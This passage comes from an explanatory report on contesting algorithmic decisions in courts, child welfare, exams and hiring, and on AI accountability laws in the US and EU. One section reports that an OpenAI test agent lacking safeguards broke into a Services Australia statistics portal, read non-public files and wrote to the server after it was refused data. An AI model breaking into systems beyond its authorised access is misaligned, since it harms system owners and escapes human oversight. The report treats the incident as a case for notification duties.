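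The prosecutors were partly right. A court mainly needs to know how often a program gives wrong answers, and tests on samples of known origin can measure that. But testers can't try every possible mixture, and an engineer who reads the code can identify the unusual ones most likely to cause errors. The appeal judges also noted that nobody independent had checked whether TrueAllele's software correctly carried out its method. Perlin had taken part in the validation studies that the defence challenged.

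Pickett succeeded where Loomis failed partly because of timing. The state had to prove at a hearing that its DNA method was reliable before a jury could hear the result, while Loomis challenged a score used at sentencing, where American courts apply looser rules to information. The appeal judges in Pickett's case also decided that a court order could protect the software's secrecy. Northpointe could have shown its formula to an expert under the same kind of order.

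A court may still admit the evidence after the defense gets access to the code. In March 2025, a trial judge at the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude STRmix results in the prosecution of Paul Caneiro, whose lawyers included Tamar Lerer, the public defender who had argued Pickett's appeal. That month, a Louisiana judge admitted TrueAllele evidence in a murder retrial, according to Cybergenetics' *Louisiana v Kendall Harrison*. Courts elsewhere also don't have to follow New Jersey on access. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that other state courts had protected the code as a trade secret, and Cybergenetics lists a Missouri court among those that refused access.

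### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

Pickett's lawyers had an expert to cross-examine. But if a police officer runs a face-recognition search and describes the result in court without knowing how the program works, the defense may have nobody to question about the program's reliability. The strict standards that American federal courts set for experts don't clearly apply when an ordinary witness presents the output.

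The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, would have held "machine-generated" evidence to the same standards as an expert's testimony. In May 2026, after mixed comments, the committee redrafted the rule to cover AI specifically (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The side offering the evidence would have to notify its opponent in advance and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate.

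The notes to the redraft would make outside evaluation useful in court. Under them, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. Judges would also consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to the system, for example through a research licence. A developer that refused researchers access could therefore make its product less useful to prosecutors, which might persuade it to grant access.

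Some critics objected to the cost of experts. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* quotes a warning about an "uneven playing field" between poor and rich litigants. This objection is stronger in civil cases than in criminal ones, where the prosecution would usually have to pay for the expert who introduces the AI evidence. A poor defendant would need an expert to respond, but already does. Other critics thought the first version could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, or that the committee was addressing a problem that had not yet arisen. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

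The committee did not publish the redraft for comment and decided to consult technical experts first. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

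Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution, which Solum (2026) summarises in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Courts generally don't let witnesses repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition to include an AI system's output, and the exceptions to the hearsay rule would then help judges decide which AI evidence to admit. The committee doubts that the existing rule applies to such output, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal would stop an officer from simply reporting that a chatbot had identified the culprit, but judges would still need a way to tell reliable programs from unreliable ones.

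Neither solution would have done much for Loomis, whose score came up at sentencing. They would do even less for families whom an agency scores before any court is involved.

### Families in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has scored families with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, the tool uses records held by public agencies to estimate the risk to the child. Staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers could not see the scores, which would stop most challenges before they began.

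Families might have had more influence while the county was designing and evaluating the tool. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) looked for signs of this in eight official documents: the county's 2014 request for proposals, a development report, an ethical review with the county's response, evaluations of the tool's rollout and effects, two FAQs, and a 2024 summary of evaluation findings. They recorded whose words appeared, how the county described people's contributions, what reasons it gave for its decisions, where in each document the public's views appeared, and what was missing. For comparison, they read another 14 documents on police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland.

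The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project, three of them early on to hear from "key external stakeholders". According to the evaluation of the tool's introduction, these stakeholders included agency staff and leaders, organisations that provide services to families, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that recorded affected families as participants.

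They also traced an objection that families had raised in earlier research, to treating poverty as a sign that parents might harm a child. Poor families use more public services and so leave more records for a tool like this one to analyse, while a family that pays for private treatment may leave none. None of the eight documents recorded this objection, even to reject it. The official account of the community meetings describes a discussion about whether the tool would collect new data, to which presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. The ethical review addressed whether the county could justify not using the most accurate predictor available, and later evaluations measured accuracy and racial disparities.

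Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap", in which an agency decides in advance what kinds of comment it will record. It might record concerns about data security but have no category for a demand not to build the system at all. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted people and documented the results.

The county has a reasonable case. It held a competition to choose the tool's developers, commissioned an ethical review before the launch and had outsiders evaluate the results, which is more than many agencies do. It says staff use the score only to help decide whether to look into a call, never to decide whether to remove a child. Without the tool, staff would search the same records by hand in a hurry or rely on instinct, and a child can die if they miss a warning.

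Staff judgement also seems to have narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county investigated calls. Workers who used their own judgement reduced the gap to 9%. That supports the county's decision to keep people in charge, but it also means the county can't credit the score with the smaller gap.

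Pandey and Saxena's evidence shows what the county put on record better than it shows what the county heard. Parents may have spoken at a meeting whose minutes were not among the eight documents, or advocacy groups may have raised the objection for them. The researchers intended to compare the official papers in each place with a document written by the community, but they list none for Allegheny and relied instead on a 2019 academic study of families' views. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, co-authored that study, so the objection did reach someone with influence over the tool. But without an official reply, a parent can't tell whether the county considered the objection and disagreed or never considered it.

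### England's exam grades in 2020

Students in England all received their results from an algorithm at the same time, which made the algorithm much easier to challenge. The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. The predictions were generous overall. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A-level grades at A or A* would have risen from about 25% to 38% in a year.

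For most classes, Ofqual's algorithm started with the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject. It adjusted these for differences in how well the new students had done in previous exams, then assigned the resulting grades in the order that teachers had ranked the students. If nobody at a school had got an A in physics for three years, an exceptional student ranked first could still get a B because there was no A to assign. For very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions.

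About 39% of the A-level grades released on 13 August were lower than teachers had predicted. Strong students at schools with weak past results had the most to lose. Private schools often have small classes, so more of their students kept their teachers' generous grades. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities.

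Ofqual had consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses. The Royal Statistical Society offered two statisticians to advise on the model, but they would not sign a confidentiality agreement that could have kept them from commenting on it for years. Ofqual published its full technical report on the same day as the results, too late for anyone to use it to prevent a bad grade. The report described testing the model on students from 2019. Teachers had not ranked those students, so Ofqual used the order of their actual exam marks, which made the test easier than the real task.

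Students could appeal only through their school, and only on narrow grounds. Instead, they protested outside the education department, and campaigners threatened to take Ofqual to court. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government withdrew the algorithm's grades and gave students the grades their teachers had predicted, except where the algorithm's grade was higher. By then, some universities had filled their courses.

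The students won without a court ruling because hundreds of thousands of families received results on the same morning and could compare them with teachers' predictions. Loomis had nothing similar to compare with his score, and families in Allegheny don't see their scores. The protests didn't settle whether the algorithm was unlawful or what tests a replacement should have to pass.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint in Amsterdam

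Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took exams at home during the pandemic using Proctorio, a program that monitors students by webcam for signs of cheating. Pocornie, who is Black, said that the program repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself to continue. In 2022, she complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an official body that judges discrimination cases.

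In December 2022, the Institute found enough evidence to presume that the software had discriminated against Pocornie. She had described her own experience and cited research showing that face detection can work less well on darker skin. Under Dutch equality law, the university then had to prove that it had not discriminated. This helped her greatly, because only the university and its supplier could get the records of what the software had done during her exams.

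Those records also helped the university. In its final ruling, in October 2023, the Institute concluded from the log data that Pocornie had not had more trouble than other students because of her skin colour, so the use of the software had not discriminated against her. But it criticised the university for not handling her complaint carefully enough. The Institute's rulings are not legally binding.

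The ruling is fair evidence about Pocornie's own exams but poor evidence about whether Proctorio works equally well for everyone. Finding out would require comparing many students of different skin colours in the same lighting, and one student's complaint doesn't oblige anyone to do that. The university could have run such a test before requiring anyone to use the software in an exam.

### Accusations from AI-writing detectors

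Students accused of having a chatbot write their essays face a similar problem. Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as predictable word choices, and estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote the text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors and chatbots have changed a lot since then, so the 61% doesn't describe current products, but the study shows why a school should ask for error rates on writers like its own students.

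Even a low error rate adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and a student submits 30, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. They may well not be, because a student with a plain, regular style could trigger the detector repeatedly, and a teacher could easily take the repetition as confirmation.

In February 2025, a student at Yale's business school sued the university over a failing grade and a year's suspension. The dispute began after staff ran his exam through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. He alleged that such tools discriminate against people whose first language isn't English. Few students can afford to sue, and at most universities a teacher or committee with no training in statistics is the first to judge the accusation.

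An accused student has less to examine than Pickett did. A laboratory can often retest a DNA sample, but a finished essay seldom contains proof of who wrote it. Drafts help if the student kept them. A fairer hearing might also include running the same detector on essays the student wrote under supervision. If the detector flags those too, its result on the disputed essay is very weak evidence against the student.

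### The price of going case by case

Courts have obtained evidence that voluntary evaluations may never produce. Cybergenetics had no reason to show its code to a defendant's expert until judges ruled that the defendant was entitled to it. Such access can help many other people, as in New York, where the city had to give up its DNA program after the review. But thousands of prosecutions had relied on the program by then, and a successful challenge mostly helps later defendants. A safety test before the city adopted the program might have spared the earlier ones.

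The cost also limits who can challenge a system. Pickett had a public defender with unusual expertise, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of similar programs, and briefs from two computer scientists and several civil liberties and defence groups. Most American defendants plead guilty, often before anyone examines the evidence closely. A lawyer with a hundred clients may reasonably decide that a plea bargain will help a client more than a year of arguing about source code. Courts therefore hear about a system's faults only when a defendant has a lawyer able to challenge it and a reason to keep fighting.

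In June 2026, New Jersey's highest court ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, which courts have accepted for generations, according to *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static* (Pease, Strauss and Goff, 2026). A ruling like this can affect every later defendant in the state. But an expert who examines a program's code under a secrecy order may be unable to tell the next defendant's lawyer about a fault, so each new defendant may have to pay someone to find it again.

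Some places give people a say before they have a case to fight. In Oakland, the city council can approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a privacy commission of residents and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena consider this the strongest of the three arrangements they studied, because the council must involve residents before it can approve a technology. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents it had requested.

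One defendant's challenge could also help others. A judge who grants access to code could let the expert report faults to other defendants' lawyers under the same secrecy terms, so a defendant with an overworked lawyer could use what Pickett's expert had found. Public defenders could share the cost of a few engineers who examine each new version of a program once, for everybody.

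## Laws and duties that oblige someone to act on a finding

A judge can order a developer to hand over its code, but usually for one defendant and after the harm. A law can impose duties on every developer or deployer in advance. For a finding about an AI system to help the people it harms, somebody needs a duty at each of six points, shown here for the invented hospital chatbot:

| Duty | What it would mean at the hospital | What happens without it |
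|---|---|---|
| To test | Someone checks the chatbot on patients like the hospital's own | Nobody knows whom it misjudges |
| To disclose | The developer reports the failures along with the 93% score | The hospital buys it on partial evidence |
| To notify | The hospital tells the woman that a chatbot ranked her | She blames a busy night |
| To answer complaints | A regulator investigates and tells her the outcome | Her letter goes into a file |
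| To repair or withdraw | The developer fixes the fault or the hospital switches the chatbot off | The next patient waits too |
| To compensate | Someone pays for her lasting injury | She bears the cost herself |

Each duty also needs someone who can enforce it. Under most of the laws below, that is a regulator, not the injured person.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent researched medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When it couldn't get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

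Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from emails and texts tabled in parliament. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) adds the meeting on 1 September and the date of the public announcement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old test and training runs |
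| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to contact Australia about the breach, 54 before it had recorded the breach and 29 afterwards. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A duty to notify would have applied to those 29 days. But data-breach laws usually put that duty on the organisation that held the data, and only for personal information. Here the data were mostly statistics and file names, and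 Services Australia didn't know that anyone had broken in.

A duty on OpenAI alone wouldn't have been enough, because the news took another nine days to get from a shared mailbox to the prime minister's office. The rule would also have to name an official recipient. Albanese's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and has set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate.

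The known harm was small, and OpenAI discovered the breach by searching its own records. A law that punished every discovery of this kind would give developers a reason not to look. A better law would set a short deadline that starts with the discovery, and punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, exam marking, policing and the triage of emergency patients. They would therefore cover the hospital's chatbot. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot,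 took effect on 2 August as planned (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Who can enforce it | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27, impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies owe an assessment to a national regulator | The regulator | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 85, complaints | The regulator must take anyone's complaint into account | Unclear: the complainant has no right to a decision under the Act | 2 August 2026 |
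| Article 86, explanation | The deployer owes an explanation to the affected person | National authorities, and courts where national law allows | 2 August 2026, with a catch |
| General-purpose models | Developers owe risk assessments and incident reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator | The AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public hospital to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The hospital has to identify the groups at risk, the harm they could suffer, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The Act's explanatory preamble suggests that the hospital could involve representatives of those groups, but doesn't require it to.

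The European Union's July amendments let organisations reuse parts of a data-protection assessment and require the AI Office to write a template questionnaire. This will save work, but it may also make it easier for a hospital to complete the assessment without talking to patients. EU data-protection law requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate".

For systems on the market before the new deadline, such as a chatbot a hospital already uses, the rules apply only after a significant change in design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

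Under Article 85, anybody, including a patients' association, can complain to the regulator about a breach of the Act. The regulator must consider the complaint in its work, but the complainant may never learn the outcome. By contrast, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, when a national regulator asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't.

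Of these rules, only Article 86 creates a duty directly to the affected person. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it entitles someone to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The woman in the hospital case could learn that a chatbot had put her in the slow queue and roughly why, but this article would not give her a right to know how often the chatbot makes that mistake.

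*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right takes effect, and the amendments did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems mostly won't apply until December 2027. A hospital's lawyers could argue that nobody can use the right until then.

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It supervises products whose maker also built the underlying model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter offices, demand data, appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. This is close to the arrangement that worked for pollution audits in Gujarat, since the company pays for evaluators it didn't choose. But national regulators still supervise medical devices and most systems used by courts and police.

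Fines go to the EU's budget, so an injured patient has to get compensation elsewhere. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A judge can order the software's maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. This might help the woman more than all three articles, because she could obtain the developer's records without first proving what was in them.

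### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice, or they can demonstrate compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

Companies that sign that chapter must have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access that evaluators should get, including the model's chain of thought and the version with the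 fewest safeguards.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes an independent evaluator as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. A non-profit that takes no money from developers would probably qualify, while a consultancy that also runs a joint business with the developer would find it harder to show that it is independent.

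The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and it can add missing facts later. If the Medicare breach had happened in Europe and counted as serious, OpenAI's first report would have been due by about 17 August.

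That report would have gone to the AI Office and possibly to national authorities. It must identify the victims or the affected group, but the code doesn't require the developer to tell them. The code also wouldn't do much for people whom a model misjudges in ordinary use. Every signatory must assess four risks, none of which covers missed heart attacks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

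### New York City's hiring audits

Better evidence on how an audit law works in practice comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by race and sex. The employers must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tools.

Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the most-selected group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. The law sets no minimum, so a ratio of 0.7 doesn't by itself oblige the employer to fix the tool or stop using it.

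For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

Nobody can tell whether the 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the absence of a report could mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't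 apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, possibly because employers hid the bad ones. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This would be rational, because a bad ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer, while the city could fine the employer at most about $547,500 a year. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios on the ground that the group made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

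The study drew mainly on employers that hire Cornell graduates, took place a few months after the law took effect, and couldn't detect notices that applicants receive only after applying. But a better sample wouldn't change its main criticism, which is about the law's design.

Auditors also had difficulty because many employers rent their software from vendors, which hold the data but have no duties under the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the city's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

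Applicants can't sue under New York City's AI hiring law, so they depend on the city's consumer and worker protection department to enforce it, and the department waits for complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

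*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT vendor, reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. That number is almost useless for estimating how many people had cause to complain, because three-quarters of calls were misrouted and few applicants knew that a tool had scored them. The department has since agreed to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

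### Promises and bills in Washington

American federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that someone fixes the problems.

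The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The companies answer to their own directors, and affected people have no role. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the signatories already had similar arrangements and had asked for stronger rules that same month.

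The accord became more specific in early December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage of the accord that leaves room for a later law. Some scepticism is reasonable, though, because seven companies promised the Biden administration independent testing before release in July 2023 (Tech Monitor's *White House secures AI safety commitment*), and three years later that promise is still voluntary.

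An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which US officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer can therefore face serious consequences for a finding without the public being able to see the test, the threshold or the reasons.

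The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would put much of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with other sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Akul Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

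According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and have outsiders audit each year whether they follow it. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The second check is much more valuable because a company with a weak framework could pass the first every year.

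The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences or restrict a model in an emergency. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act on known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without that change, the government might have to wait even after a verifier found a framework inadequate.

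Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, appears weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

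Both bills address catastrophes, so they would do little for a defendant whose risk score is wrong. State laws on how organisations use AI may matter more in that case. The package behind the FRONTIER Act would for three years override state rules on how developers build models, but it would leave state rules on use, consumer protection and civil rights in place.

### California's rules and whistleblowers

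California has both kinds of law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law as signed doesn't require them to use any. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law defines incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophe, so a breach like the one in Australia probably wouldn't count.

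Rules from the state's privacy regulator give individuals more rights. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, loans or healthcare must tell people beforehand, explain its use on request and often let them opt out. The rules also require some businesses to have regular cybersecurity audits, but don't require audits of whether their decisions are right. They don't bind courts or county agencies, and they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, which could give businesses the same loophole that employers have in New York.

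All these laws rely on developers to report their own failures, and often only an employee would know if a developer had failed to do so. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They can sue if the company retaliates, and large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

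This would have been an uncertain defence for Tomek Korbak, who believes OpenAI dismissed him for communicating with METR, because METR isn't a public authority. An employee who noticed that a medical chatbot was missing heart attacks would also have to rely on general employment law, since SB 53 concerns catastrophes.

The EU code covers "any person" who gives authorities information from their work about systemic risks, which can include contractors. But its protection is weaker than a ban on retaliation, because it lists the absence of retaliation as one of several signs of a good safety culture, joined by "and/or". The EU's whistleblower directive bans retaliation, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. In some circumstances, it also protects people who go to the press. Legislators could usefully extend protection to employees who tell outside evaluators.

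### Voluntary arrangements or enforceable rights

Voluntary arrangements are faster than legislation. The companies that signed the accord in September agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but hospitals won't have to assess their high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. By then, developers will have replaced the models that legislators had in mind.

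Voluntary agreements are also more flexible than laws. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether an agent will deceive its developer, and a method written into a statute could be obsolete within a year. The EU's delay shows how hard it is to enforce rules before the standards exist. A developer may also show more to an evaluator it trusts to keep its information confidential than to a regulator that could fine it or have to release its files. METR, for example, obtained its employee-level access to Anthropic by agreement.

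These are good reasons to leave the choice of tests flexible, but weaker reasons to let a developer decide whether, when and to whom to report a breach. Reporting deadlines don't go out of date as tests do, and a confidential report to a regulator needn't reveal trade secrets. Voluntary arrangements also tend to cover only those who negotiate them. Patients and defendants didn't sign the accord, and they would have nobody to complain to if the companies dropped it.

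New York's experience is a strong argument against relying too much on legislation. Its law required independent audits and publication of the results, yet two years later the city couldn't tell which employers were breaking it. Most of the causes were avoidable. A law could cover tools based on what they do rather than how much employers claim to rely on them, collect every report in one public register, and state what must happen after a bad result. Wright and colleagues recommend the first two changes and suggest a minimum impact ratio.

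A right to sue would help when a regulator does nothing. But employers already hide bad ratios because they fear lawsuits, and more lawsuits could make that worse. Legislators could limit this by protecting employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool by a set date, while letting applicants sue those that hide the result or keep using the tool unchanged.

Under the amended AI Act, a company under investigation can also offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. American legislators could take a similar approach with the accord by letting companies design their own controls and then holding them to those controls. Affected people would benefit only if the commitments named them, for example by requiring a developer to tell a hospital's patients about a fault within a fixed number of days.
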